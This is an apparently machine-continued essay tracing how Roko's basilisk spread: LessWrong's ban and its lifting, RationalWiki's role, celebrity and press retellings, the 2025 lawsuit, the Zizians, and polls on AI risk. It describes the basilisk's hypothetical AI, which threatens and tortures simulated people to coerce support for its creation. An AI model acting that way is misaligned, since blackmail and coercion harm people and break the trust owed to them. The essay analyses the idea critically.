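
PDVk was right to ask whether the sources were independent, as the documented route through Sandifer and Riggio shows. But PDVk was wrong to say that "all" of them were copies, because Finley's TechCrunch article came out in November 2013, when Wikipedia's page for LessWrong was still a redirect and Gerard had not yet begun working on RationalWiki's neoreaction article. The origins of the Breitbart and Frankfurter Allgemeine articles were unknown, so neither PDVk nor Gerard could show whether those two were independent.

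The dispute would have been easier to settle if the two had separated the claim that neoreactionaries posted on LessWrong from the claim that the movement began there. Finley's article was good evidence for the first but none for the second. By late 2026, Wikipedia's editors were making roughly this distinction. They wrote that LessWrong had attracted some people affiliated with neoreaction and that Yudkowsky strongly rejected the movement, and they had restored a survey figure.

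### Manifest and later contacts

Tracingwoodgrains describes rationalists and neoreactionaries as separate groups that did not particularly like each other. One reader of his investigation replied that even if this had once been true, it no longer was, and that the two groups now also met in person. The reader cited Manifest, a 2024 conference about prediction markets that drew many rationalists, and Yarvin's afterparty.

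This is a reasonable objection to the idea of two separate groups. Yudkowsky's and Alexander's rejections didn't commit their readers to the same view, and some people in the community were evidently willing to spend an evening with Yarvin. The party doesn't show how many of them agreed with him, and it can't support the claim that LessWrong incubated neoreaction, because it took place 17 years after he started his blog.

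## How Yudkowsky and LessWrong responded

LessWrong had no official account of the basilisk until October 2015. Before then, its moderators deleted comments on the subject, and Yudkowsky defended himself on other websites, usually to people who had already heard the story from others.

### The ban in practice

The ban made the basilisk hard to discuss on LessWrong, but members kept trying. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* describes contorted posts that discussed the idea without saying what it was. Newcomers who read these posts could tell that LessWrong had a secret, but not why most members thought it was silly. Mitchell Porter, a member, complained that a "legend was born" because people had hurried to hide the topic when they could have openly asked whether the threat made sense.

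The protests of late 2010 did not get the ban lifted. According to RationalWiki, other members took the threat to email right-wing bloggers seriously. Yudkowsky's refusal to give in to the threat was consistent with his advice to Roko about blackmail.

In 2014, after Slate's article came out, Yudkowsky also removed people from LessWrong's Facebook group without warning. One of them complained in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* that several of those removed had taken part in discussions of the article. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't known the group existed until people told him it was making a terrible impression, and that he had banned everyone he saw making more than one stupid comment. He said only some of them had been mocking the basilisk, but he considered those people fair targets. A commenter found the timing "awfully coincidental". Someone Yudkowsky had banned asked what the stupid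 comment had been and whether they could atone for it.

Moderators often ban people for bad comments, but these people had just been discussing an article about Yudkowsky's censorship, and he gave them no reason for the bans, so they naturally connected the bans to the discussion.

### The uncensored thread on Reddit

About two and a half years after Roko's post, Yudkowsky started a Reddit thread where LessWrong's members could discuss forbidden subjects, and he joined in when they discussed the basilisk. The fullest account of what he did there comes from RationalWiki's editors, who disapproved of it. They report that he wanted to call the basilisk "the Babyfucker", although its existing name was already in general use. Presumably he hoped people would be embarrassed to repeat the new name, but it is unlikely to have reassured anyone who had come to the thread to find out whether he was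 being reasonable.

The editors' other complaint is that Yudkowsky kept telling people their arguments were flawed but wouldn't explain why, because he thought an explanation could be dangerous. His refusal followed from his position, since someone who fears that an unknown version of an argument might work can't safely show in public where each version fails. But readers couldn't tell whether he was withholding a good objection or had none. He had given Roko two objections in July 2010, but then deleted both from LessWrong with the rest of the thread.

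Porter was more forthcoming in a comment on Reddit, where he described an evil AI called Egbert that will torture puppies unless Tom Carmody of New York buys the complete works of Robert Sheckley, a science fiction writer. Tom and Egbert never meet. Egbert has chosen to simulate a man who happens to imagine an AI exactly like Egbert, and Tom happens to have imagined one and to take his daydream seriously enough to buy the books. A reader can follow the example without knowing any decision theory and see how much of a coincidence the threat requires, though the example doesn't prove that acausal blackmail fails.

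### Yudkowsky's reasons

Yudkowsky gave a fuller explanation on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled at" Roko before deleting the post. He had been "indignant to the point of genuine emotional shock" because Roko apparently believed he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture anyone who thought of it, and had promptly published it. Yudkowsky thought this was a rotten thing to do to readers whether or not the idea was correct. He said he had then made things worse by not adding long disclaimers that he didn't believe Roko's scenario, and that he would not have written anything if he had known how far the story would spread.

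Yudkowsky has also called removing the post "a huge mistake". But in 2014 he still defended the rule behind the deletion, that people should not post possible information hazards on the internet. He feared that "some unknown variant" of Roko's argument might be dangerous, and saw no benefit in publishing it.

On those assumptions the rule is sensible, because even a small risk outweighs a benefit of zero. The assumption about benefits stops being true once people have heard the argument and are frightened, since they gain something from reading the objections. Say that a share *s* of the people who might see the argument on LessWrong will hear about it elsewhere anyway. Let *H* be the average harm of learning about it, including nightmares and any small risk of real blackmail, and *R* the average relief that somebody who already knows about it gets from the objections. A ban spares the rest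 of the readers the harm and denies the first group the relief, so it does more good than harm only if

(1 − *s*) × *H* > *s* × *R*

If one reader in ten will hear of the argument elsewhere, the ban is worthwhile as long as the harm is more than a ninth of the relief. If nine in ten will, the harm has to be more than nine times the relief. Yudkowsky could reasonably have thought in July 2010 that he was in the first situation. After Slate's article and *xkcd*, he was much closer to the second, partly because of the ban.

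RationalWiki's editors objected to the ban for this reason, and their advice section later gave frightened readers some of the counterarguments that LessWrong's moderators had deleted.

Members discussed the rule itself when the ban ended. One member, ChristianKl, compared Yudkowsky to a programmer who can't find a security hole in his code but adds extra protection anyway. Another, anon85, answered that programmers make code safer by letting many people examine it, and that banning discussion "is almost never correct". ChristianKl replied that a public discussion was more like running untested code on a critical system. This reply has some merit, because people can inspect a program without running it but can't inspect an idea without thinking about it. By then, though, anyone with a search engine could find the basilisk, and the ban only limited discussion of it on LessWrong.

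Their underlying disagreement was over whether a dangerous version could exist. Anon85 said nobody could know enough about an AI that doesn't exist yet to understand its motives. Viliam, another member, thought that even if Roko's version failed, a public debate would lead clever people to compete to find one that worked, since many members enjoyed decision theory and couldn't resist a challenge.

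Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth knew enough to be blackmailed in this way. If so, the decision theory posed little danger to his readers in 2010, and the nightmares were the main reason left for keeping the ban. The possibility that people might learn more later would be a reason for caution about new research on acausal blackmail, but not for deleting comments about an old post that magazines had already described.

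Rob Bensinger defended Yudkowsky against RationalWiki's misreading of Roko, but he criticized the deletion on grounds that apply whether or not the idea was dangerous. He argued that if somebody might be able to repair Roko's argument, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public, and that if nobody could, continuing to ban the topic was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real information hazards.

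Yudkowsky's critics also misread his old reply. V_V, who had blamed the ban for RationalWiki's influence, thought Yudkowsky had been "genuinely scared" and attributed to him a passage about a person at the Singularity Institute who had terrible nightmares. Bensinger pointed out that Yudkowsky was quoting Roko there. Bensinger also thought V_V's main conclusion was less new than it seemed, because Yudkowsky had already said openly that he was worried about possible variants of Roko's argument.

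### The argument about *xkcd*

Yudkowsky's most public attempt to correct the story was a long Reddit comment about *xkcd* 1450 in November 2014. One LessWrong member counted twelve paragraphs about RationalWiki, which the comic did not mention. A Reddit moderator removed the comment under a rule that begins "Be nice", told Yudkowsky to keep his "personal vendetta" out of the forum, and deleted most of the replies. LessWrong members immediately posted a link to a saved copy. The moderators later restored an edited version of the comment and much of the discussion.

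Yudkowsky wanted to explain that RationalWiki's account was wrong. One LessWrong member wrote that his explanation had cleared things up, but that he should have given it earlier. Another suggested toning down the sarcasm in one of his earlier Reddit comments and turning it into an article for the site. Someone also posted his comment to a Reddit forum about other people's arguments, where readers who had never heard of RationalWiki learned that he was furious with it.

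Members of LessWrong gave Yudkowsky a lot of advice. One suggested an amused tone and drafted a statement in which he said that he had overreacted and that "everyone else over-reacted to my over-reaction". This would have been better received, but the draft also had him say that he had never taken the basilisk seriously. That would have been misleading, because he had taken arguments of this kind seriously enough to ban them for years. Another draft made the opposite mistake by having him confess that he had believed in the threat and then changed his mind. TobyBartels pointed out that Yudkowsky had never believed in it. A third member proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI, and several others said they would buy one.

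Ilya Shpitser gave better advice. He wanted a short message that anybody could understand, repeated until people got tired of it. The message would say that the original response was an overreaction, that it is sensible to remove things that make some people anxious, and that there is serious research behind the thought experiment, just as there is quantum mechanics behind Schrödinger's cat. All three points were accurate or at least defensible, and Yudkowsky could make them without explaining acausal blackmail. Shpitser also told Yudkowsky's defenders to stop mentioning "Newcomb-like problems", a phrase he guessed ten people in the world really understood. Vaniver, another member, posted the message in the *xkcd* discussions and credited Shpitser.

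Other members doubted that any response would work. One argued that critics would accuse Yudkowsky of hiding something if he kept quiet and of taking it too seriously if he replied. That member had a point about his more determined critics, but most people who looked up a joke in a comic had no opinion of him yet. Another thought he should state the facts and not worry about how he sounded. Artaxerxes called the episode a missed opportunity, because Munroe had introduced a very large audience to the dangers of superintelligent AI, but LessWrong's members were once again arguing about the basilisk.

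They also argued about V_V's view that Yudkowsky had lost the right to complain about RationalWiki because of the ban. ThisSpaceAvailable objected that someone who helps cause a problem still has the right to complain about what others do. That seems right. The ban explains why so many people depended on RationalWiki, but its editors were still responsible for what they wrote.

Alexander Kruel, the former member who had become a critic of the Institute, took part in the same discussion. When another member directed newcomers to Yudkowsky's latest explanations, Kruel told them to read all of Yudkowsky's comments on the topic in chronological order. This was fair advice, because Yudkowsky wrote the later comments after the press had embarrassed him. In one of the early comments, from July 2010, he said he expected a Friendly AI to protect people from blackmail, which supports his later account.

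Kruel stayed interested in the subject, and according to a LessWrong member, he was moderating a Reddit forum about the basilisk in 2022. Members have tended to judge him more kindly than David Gerard. In *All of Pablo's Comments + Replies*, the LessWrong member Pablo saw "a vast difference" between the two in how much damage they had done and how honest they were. From memory, he rated Kruel's responsiveness to argument as decent and Gerard's as "null". RationalWiki's editors had made corrections to their basilisk article by 2021, which counts slightly against that verdict on Gerard, although other editors may have made them.

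### The end of the ban

LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015, when Bensinger announced that the site had a new page about the basilisk. The page covered Roko's argument, the decision theory behind it and the consequences of the deletion. Bensinger hoped people would no longer have to reconstruct the affair from rumors, and invited members to send outsiders to the page. Moderators could still delete "particularly low-quality discussions" under the site's ordinary rules.

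Members had asked for a page like this at least since the *xkcd* comic, 11 months earlier. One of them, gjm, wanted a calm, factual article, preferably by Yudkowsky. He did not write it himself because he expected other members to delete or fight over his version, and he thought it should come from somebody with high standing who had previously supported the ban. The ban was therefore still discouraging people who wanted to correct the record, even after moderators had largely stopped enforcing it.

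A reader under Bensinger's announcement asked, "So do I have to worry or not? I'm very confused". Bensinger answered, "No".

LessWrong's wiki page slowly changed what outsiders wrote. Wikipedia's editors eventually relied on it more than on any other source for their basilisk article. In the 2016 survey, five months after the page appeared, LessWrong's wiki was already the third most common place where respondents had read Roko's argument, behind his own post and RationalWiki. But in 2022 a weary member estimated that someone still came to LessWrong about once a year to ask what the basilisk was.

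### Whom members blame

LessWrong's members still disagree about why the story spread. Many mention the Streisand effect, but in 2015 Houshalter argued that people notice only the censorship that fails. On Reddit, whose software LessWrong then used, a bot deleted posts about Tesla from a large technology forum for over a year before anyone noticed. If moderators had quietly removed Roko's post, perhaps nobody would remember it.

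This is a good objection to the idea that censorship always backfires, but only a weak defense of Yudkowsky. He insulted Roko in capital letters and left a notice about psychological damage, both in front of people who kept copies of the site. LessWrong's new page similarly advises anyone with a serious information hazard to be careful about *visibly* suppressing it.

One newcomer suspected that Yudkowsky was so clever that he must have foreseen all this and had done it for publicity. Bensinger thought anger and haste were a much more likely explanation. Another member said that the publicity had been bad and that nobody seemed to have benefited.

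Bensinger described the claim that people had used the basilisk to raise money as "citogenesis", and thought other sites had picked it up from RationalWiki. That could explain how one mistake spread, but not why journalists wanted to write about a deleted forum post.

Other members blame Gerard. One wrote in 2022 that RationalWiki had so few active editors that a single person's grudge could become the wiki's official position. Another replied that anyone who asked about RationalWiki on LessWrong would get an answer that assumed LessWrong was right. Gerard's grudge, if he had one, may explain why he defended the basilisk's place in Wikipedia for years, but it can't explain how the story began, because an anonymous editor had already mocked the idea on RationalWiki while Gerard was still on good terms with LessWrong's members.

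Bensinger put "a big part of the blame" on LessWrong's moderation, even though he worked for the organization Yudkowsky had founded. The best evidence for his view comes from RationalWiki's editors, who write that members often posted silly extensions of the site's favorite ideas and that other readers downvoted and ignored almost all of them. Readers would probably have done the same with Roko's post if Yudkowsky had left it alone. But even if Gerard had never edited RationalWiki, Nitasha Tiku could still have heard about the basilisk from the members she met, and the ban would still have made it sound important.

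### The 2025 lawsuit against RationalWiki's foundation

In April 2025 several people with articles about them on RationalWiki sued its owner, the nonprofit RationalMedia Foundation, for defamation. Wikipedia's article on RationalWiki reports that the two sides settled out of court the same month, after some concern that the foundation might have to dissolve. The foundation agreed to delete the articles about the plaintiffs. Pablo wrote on LessWrong that there were eight plaintiffs and that all but one had settled. He added that RationalWiki was considering whether to remove similar articles before anyone else sued.

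The settlement doesn't show that the deleted articles were false. A small nonprofit that might not survive a lawsuit has a strong reason to settle even if it expects to win.

There is no report that the foundation deleted any page about LessWrong, Yudkowsky or the basilisk. Pablo described the deleted pages as biographical entries on the plaintiffs, and LessWrong was not a plaintiff. Some of the plaintiffs had invited someone who could have joined the lawsuit on behalf of LessWrong and Lightcone, the organization that runs the site, but that person declined.

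Pablo welcomed the settlement, calling RationalWiki "one of the biggest online threats to rational discourse" and saying its articles had ruined careers and held back research. The person who had declined to sue was, on balance, sad about the settlement. They thought RationalWiki was one of the better targets for a libel suit, but that libel law is so easy to abuse that making such suits normal would do much more harm than the wiki ever had. Other members thought Pablo was exaggerating. One called his description "a wild overstatement", but was surprised to see from Google Trends that RationalWiki had reached far more people than LessWrong until very recently.

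A member who respected the decision not to sue asked what the alternative was. The member wrote that people had dismissed the risk of human extinction because their top Google result was a page on RationalWiki. The person who had declined to sue suggested that Google could rank such pages lower or attach readers' corrections to them, and that AI chatbots could check the pages' claims. They also thought RationalWiki's influence had already fallen a long way, and would have fallen sooner if investigations of its editors like the one tracingwoodgrains did in 2024 had come earlier.

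## Retellings since 2015 and how far RationalWiki shaped the public image

On 26 October 2015, three weeks after LessWrong lifted the ban, the Canadian musician Grimes released a video for her song "Flesh Without Blood" that featured a character called Rococo Basilisk. Since then, people have mostly heard the story through celebrity news, television, podcasts and books. Many of these people had no other reason to hear of LessWrong.

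### Grimes, Musk and the explainers of 2018

The character's name was a pun on rococo, an ornate eighteenth-century style. Grimes said the character was "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" and was also a bit like Marie Antoinette. The basilisk in the video was therefore the victim, whereas on LessWrong the word had meant the idea or the AI. Nobody has established where Grimes found the story. Slate's article had been out for 15 months by then, and RationalWiki's for longer.

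In spring 2018 Elon Musk thought of the same pun, searched for it and found that Grimes had used it first. He contacted her, they began dating, and on 7 May he tweeted "Rococo basilisk" shortly before they appeared together at the Met Gala. According to the March 2026 version of Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk*, Grimes later said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke. She may have been exaggerating, but the remark suggests that few of her listeners knew the name, even after Slate and *xkcd* had mentioned it.

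A columnist for Maclean's, a Canadian magazine, credited Musk and Grimes with taking the basilisk out of "Internet nerd forums" and into the mainstream media. Slate and Business Insider had already brought it to the mainstream media in 2014, but there seems to have been more coverage in 2018. Of the 32 references in the Wikipedia copy, ten date from 2018, more than from any other year, and only two from 2014. Six of the ten from 2018 are about the couple or use them to introduce the story. This is a rough measure, since Wikipedia's editors cite whatever is easy to find.

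The journalists had to explain Roko's argument quickly in stories about a celebrity couple, and most of them changed it. Daniel Oberhaus of Vice correctly wrote that the AI was supposed to pursue human good and that the idea came from coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). But in his version the AI kills people who didn't help to create it, because they are "impeding progress". Roko's AI punished people so that they would foresee the punishment and give more beforehand. Oberhaus's version leaves out this incentive, so the killing would achieve nothing, because nobody can impede the creation of an AI that already exists.

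In The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, Sophie Ward gave the torture a different purpose, to "deter insurrection". She also said that Yudkowsky considered Roko's idea an information hazard, then defined the term as a risk from spreading "(true) information", so readers could easily conclude that he thought Roko was right. The Maclean's columnist called the AI malevolent but, unlike most of the 2014 articles, reported that LessWrong's users had disputed the argument and explained their objection that an AI would gain nothing from torturing people once it existed.

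In November a writer for The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, warned that people who learn about the basilisk "often wish they'd never learned of it". Roko said this about himself, and RationalWiki's editors quoted him at the top of their article, but there is no evidence that people often feel this way.

Vice, Maclean's and The Conversation don't mention RationalWiki. Oberhaus described a well-meaning AI. He can't have taken that from Slate, where David Auerbach had described an evil one, but by 2018 he could have found it on LessWrong's own page. Before LessWrong's members published that page in October 2015, a writer who knew that the AI was a Friendly one had probably read RationalWiki or something based on it. Since then, that detail has been only weak evidence of a writer's sources.

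Grimes returned to the subject on 28 November 2018 with "We Appreciate Power". According to its press release, people who listened to the song would be less likely to have their offspring deleted by "future General AI overlords". Two days later, somebody added the basilisk to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes. The site's entry, *Roko's basilisk*, cites Slate, celebrity and music coverage, and LessWrong's wiki.

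### Television, a scholar and a book

The HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* mentioned the basilisk slightly before Musk did. According to *Rokos Basilisk*, an online history of the joke, the programmer Gilfoyle brought it up in an April 2018 episode. This history isn't very reliable, since it says Roko deliberately copied the name from David Langford's story, when another user had suggested the name. The A.V. Club's review of the episode, *Facing the uncanny valley, Silicon Valley misses the chance*, discusses Gilfoyle's fears about connecting an AI to the company's network but doesn't mention the basilisk, so viewers could evidently follow the plot without knowing the reference. A play called *Roko's Basilisk* ran at a Washington festival in July 2018, and an episode of *Black Mirror* referred to the idea in 2025.

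Beth Singler's 2018 article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, is one of the few retellings that cite RationalWiki. Three of its 23 references are to the site: its article on LessWrong, its copy of Roko's post, and its screenshot of Yudkowsky's reply. Singler doesn't cite RationalWiki's article on the basilisk, but she does cite Slate, LessWrong's wiki page and two of Yudkowsky's comments from 2014. She therefore used RationalWiki at least partly as an archive, because its editors had kept documents she needed that LessWrong's moderators had deleted.

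Singler argues that people can hold religious ideas in a secular form without recognizing them as religious. She was interested in the contrast between a community's rejection of religion and its expectation of a powerful being with its own purposes. RationalWiki's editors and Charlie Stross had already compared the basilisk to religion, but Singler, an anthropologist of religion, could have made the comparison without them. *Redux*, a later explainer on the science blog The Last Word on Nothing, took the comparison from Singler, so its readers got it from a scholar.

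The British journalist Tom Chivers relied more on interviews for *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). *Book Review*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, called it the first book-length study of the rationalist community and "a triumph". Chivers had met many of the community's best-known members in person, though Yudkowsky would only answer technical questions over Skype. In Chivers's explanation of the basilisk, the AI promises not to copy a person's mind and torture the copy for billions of subjective years if the person works to create the AI as fast as possible. His access to members gave him an alternative to RationalWiki, but hostile writers could still quote that passage by itself.

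### The New York Times and Slate Star Codex

In February 2021 the New York Times published "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", Cade Metz's article about Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex and the people around it. According to Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, the newspaper had been expected to print a largely positive article about Alexander's early warnings of the coronavirus. Alexander deleted his blog in June 2020 to protest the newspaper's plan to publish his surname, and 513,000 people read his explanation. He later left his job and started writing under his full name.

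In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander answered four of Metz's criticisms. The most serious was that he had "aligned himself" with Charles Murray, whose claims about race and IQ Metz then described. In the post Metz had used, Alexander agreed with Murray about something else. Both doubted that a 55-year-old truck driver could be taught to program, and both favored a guaranteed basic income. Metz's sentence was narrowly accurate, but most readers would have misunderstood what the two men agreed about.

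Metz also reported that Alexander had compared some feminists to the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Alexander replied that he had meant a particular group, which he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal. By 2017 he had crossed the sentence out and asked people to stop quoting it. He denied being a bad ally to women in technology. He thought most of the field's gender gap began with girls losing interest by high school, and he had written that men and women did not differ in average ability.

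He conceded the last criticism, that he had social connections to right-wing figures in Silicon Valley, but thought it meant little. He had once exchanged about two sentences with Peter Thiel at a party and had written a 30,000-word condemnation of one of the other people Metz named.

Alexander believed the newspaper was punishing him for embarrassing it. His evidence was that people "in the know" had warned him to expect this. They may have been right, but an unfair article doesn't prove revenge, because journalists also write unfairly about people they have no quarrel with.

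TracingWoodgrains quotes more of the message in which David Gerard boasted of the material he had sent Metz. Gerard said he could "see the ghosts of what i sent" in the published text, but complained that the newspaper had put it through a "mealymouthed centrist filter". He wrote elsewhere that it wasn't the article "we wanted". Gerard was well placed to recognize his own material, but he was also boasting, and without a list of what he sent, nobody can check how much Metz used. The Voldemort line could plausibly have come from Gerard, but Alexander said hostile writers had favored it for years, so Metz could have got it from any of them.

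Gerard helped as a private source, so even if his help was important, it would show that RationalWiki's leading writer on LessWrong influenced a newspaper, not that the wiki's articles did. The subject was also different, since none of Alexander's four answers is about the basilisk. Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, thought Metz's underlying claim was that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He joked that this was completely correct, because some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things. That is true of any education, so it doesn't show whether LessWrong's readers were more likely than others to adopt such beliefs.

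The economics newsletter Noahpinion objected that the article encouraged a mistaken belief that Silicon Valley is full of right-wingers. Journalists had portrayed LessWrong's members as gullible in 2014, but by 2021 the argument was over whether they were politically dangerous. The article was still disputed three years later, when ZMD questioned Metz critically about it in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*.

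### The Zizians

In 2025 the basilisk became part of a crime story, as journalists covered killings linked to the Zizians, the followers of Ziz LaSota. In July the New York Times published Christopher Beam's "She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then the Killings Started". Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* quotes an explanation from Anna Salamon, then director of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that grew out of the same community. She blamed an "all-or-nothing thing" about AI, the belief that it will bring either utopia or death for everyone, and said this was already partway to "doomsday cult dynamics". Her explanation is a serious criticism of her own community, but it doesn't depend on anyone believing in the basilisk.

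The video series The Why Files made the connection much more directly in a 2026 episode called *Roko's basilisk*. The podcast version was titled *The Murder Cult Started By A Banned Post*. The description says that "people were having nightmares" within hours of Roko's post, that the idea inspired a cult, and that six people are dead. It adds that some of the most powerful people in AI still won't talk about it.

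Most of this is wrong or unsupported. The claim about nightmares repeats an old exaggeration of Roko's remark about one person. Musk joked about the basilisk in public, and Yudkowsky has discussed it at length. LaSota's fear of being tortured for trying to save the world is some evidence that ideas like this disturbed her, but it can't show that a 2010 forum post started the group.

### Four explanations of why the story lasted

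People usually attribute the basilisk's fame to RationalWiki's articles, the ban, Slate or the story itself. These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Main cause | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| RationalWiki's articles | Outsiders learn of the basilisk from the wiki, and later writers cite it or share its mistakes | A newspaper mentioned the basilisk in July 2012, before Gerard's main work on the separate article; bloggers copied the wiki in 2013, but few later journalists cited it |
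| The ban | Outsiders first hear of a forbidden subject, and interest falls after October 2015 | Early reports were about secrecy and rumors, but interest grew again in 2018 |
| Slate's article | Little interest before July 2014, and later writers repeat its headline and mistakes | Searches had risen by late 2012, but many later writers did use the headline |
| The story's own appeal | People with no interest in LessWrong retell it and change it freely | Musicians, comedians and podcasters did this, mostly after 2014 |

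Nitasha Tiku's 2012 article in the New York Observer mentioned the basilisk two years before Slate's article and some months before Gerard began his heavy work on RationalWiki's separate article. It is the best evidence that the story could reach the press without either.

RationalWiki had carried a few mocking lines about the idea since shortly after the ban, so Tiku could have seen them. But the rumor of a nervous breakdown that she printed isn't in the wiki's surviving early text, so gossip among the members she met is the more likely source. Her article still can't show that the basilisk would have become famous without RationalWiki, because a newspaper can print a rumor that readers soon forget.

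The ban's effect is harder to separate from the story's own appeal, because outsiders have nearly always heard about the two together. Stuart Armstrong's early 2010 posts about an AI that threatens to torture copies of its guard and about acausal blackmail offer a partial comparison. Yudkowsky did not ban either post when it appeared, and neither became nearly as famous as the basilisk, although each had the torture or the blackmail that supposedly makes the basilisk irresistible. The comparison favors the ban as the explanation for the basilisk's fame, but not decisively, because Roko's threat was aimed at his own readers, which makes a story more fun to pass on, while Armstrong's was aimed at an imaginary guard.

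The largest wave of coverage came two and a half years after the ban ended, when anyone could discuss the subject. This suggests that the ban did more than make people curious about something forbidden. By then the ban had become part of the story. The Herald asked in its headline why the theory was so disturbing that it was banned, and the title of the 2026 podcast mentioned the banned post. Neither the ban nor the other three explanations account for two celebrities thinking of the same pun, and without the celebrities 2018 might have brought little coverage of the basilisk.

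Readers can understand some of the later jokes without knowing about LessWrong. In September 2025 people noticed that Rocco Bassilico was the name of the executive in charge of smart glasses at the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, and one post about him got more than 10,000 likes in a day. To get the joke, readers only had to know that Roko's basilisk had something to do with AI.

Slate's influence is easiest to see in how later writers echoed its headline. Oberhaus wrote that people "so often" cited the basilisk as the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and Ward used "terrifying" in a subheading. Auerbach's claim about users close to a breakdown was still circulating in July 2026. Slate also gave cautious writers a professional publication to cite.

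Counting citations understates RationalWiki's influence, because a journalist who learns the story from a wiki and then finds it in a magazine will usually cite the magazine. Shared wording and mistakes can show influence even without a citation, but they too point to RationalWiki mainly in blogs and forums from 2013 and 2014.

The clearest later example of RationalWiki's influence is from August 2020, when a Freethought Blogs writer called it "the definitive source on the subject", said it already contained most of what was in the post, and sent distressed readers there for refutations. In the comments, one reader thought an AI that tortures people couldn't be friendly, then quoted RationalWiki's explanation of why Roko had meant a Friendly one. Although the blogger relied on RationalWiki, they rejected the worst accusation against LessWrong, that the basilisk was a way to raise money, because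 Yudkowsky would then have promoted it instead of banning it.

LessWrong members have attributed much more influence to RationalWiki. In 2025 one of them estimated that a decade earlier about two thirds of negative statements about the community could be traced to Gerard and RationalWiki, and the other third to Alexander Kruel's blog. This can't be literally true, because it leaves no share for Tiku, Stross or anyone else who formed an opinion independently. Another member thought LessWrong would be "much, much more respected" without RationalWiki. Neither supported their claim with a list of statements and their sources.

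RationalWiki's lead over LessWrong on Google Trends doesn't show how many people read its pages on LessWrong or the basilisk. As one member replied, most of the interest in RationalWiki probably came from its articles on subjects such as Donald Trump and feminism.

RationalWiki was probably most influential between early 2013 and October 2015, when LessWrong had no competing page, so people who heard a joke about the basilisk and wanted an explanation were likely to read RationalWiki's. The 2016 survey supports this for LessWrong's readers. For other people, most of the evidence for 2018 and later points to Slate, LessWrong's page and the celebrity coverage.

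### Whether a search result led people to dismiss AI risk

After the 2025 lawsuit, a LessWrong member blamed RationalWiki's place at the top of Google's results for people dismissing the risk of human extinction. This could have happened, but the member didn't name any such people or say how many there were.

For RationalWiki to have made someone take the risk from AI less seriously than they otherwise would have, it would have to rank at or near the top for whatever they searched, and they would have to read the page and believe it. The evidence on ranking consists of two members' reports, from 2014 and 2022, about searches for the basilisk and for LessWrong. Someone who searched for the dangers of AI might have seen different pages.

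The evidence that people thought less of LessWrong after reading about the basilisk comes from only two people, the surprised MetaFilter reader and the LessWrong member's friend who dismissed everyone on the site. Neither is reported to have changed their mind about AI.

Saved copies of old search results would show what people saw when they looked up AI risk. Researchers could also give some readers RationalWiki's article and others a neutral explanation of the basilisk, and ask both groups about AI before and after reading. Nobody seems to have published anything like this, so the claim still depends on anecdotes.

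### A community's reputation and the case for AI risk

RationalWiki did not prevent the public from worrying about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive opinion in every one. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

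National polls are a poor way to detect an effect of this size, though. Even under the generous assumptions that a million American adults had read RationalWiki's articles and that all of them had stopped worrying about AI as a result, the share of concerned adults would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points. No ordinary poll could distinguish that from chance. But the effect on the field could still have been large if those readers included many journalists, researchers or donors.

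The polls also don't measure LessWrong's reputation. A person can fear AI because of films, experience with chatbots or the news, and still think LessWrong's members are ridiculous. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, published in September, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Jacob Coxon's resignation had attracted so much attention when many earlier warnings about AI had not. People could learn about the danger from news like this without having heard of Roko or Yudkowsky.

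In 2012, Holden Karnofsky advised against giving to the Singularity Institute but took the danger from AI seriously. Other critics have not separated the two issues. Carl Brown, who writes as Internet of Bugs, used the basilisk to argue against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* reprinted his argument in July 2026. Brown quoted Chivers, Slate and a sentence about the ban from LessWrong's own page, and told readers that the story showed "what kind of crazy underlies all this SuperAI nonsense".

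Brown acknowledged that some people who fear AI reject every version of the basilisk, but he thought the story still revealed the powers they attribute to a superintelligence, including the power to bring people back to torture them. He is probably right that this makes the subject sound like fantasy to outsiders. But the usual argument about AI risk doesn't require a machine that can copy the dead. It starts from the possibility that people will build something more capable than themselves that doesn't care about them, whereas Roko's AI does care about them. Rejecting Roko's argument therefore doesn't show whether the usual one is sound.

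It can still be reasonable to judge an argument partly by the people who make it. Most readers can't check claims about future machines themselves, and a strange post followed by an angry ban is some evidence of poor judgment. This mattered more around 2012, when Yudkowsky and the Institute were among the few working on the problem and depended on donations. Ridicule could have driven away donors or colleagues then, and polls taken in 2026 can't show whether it did.
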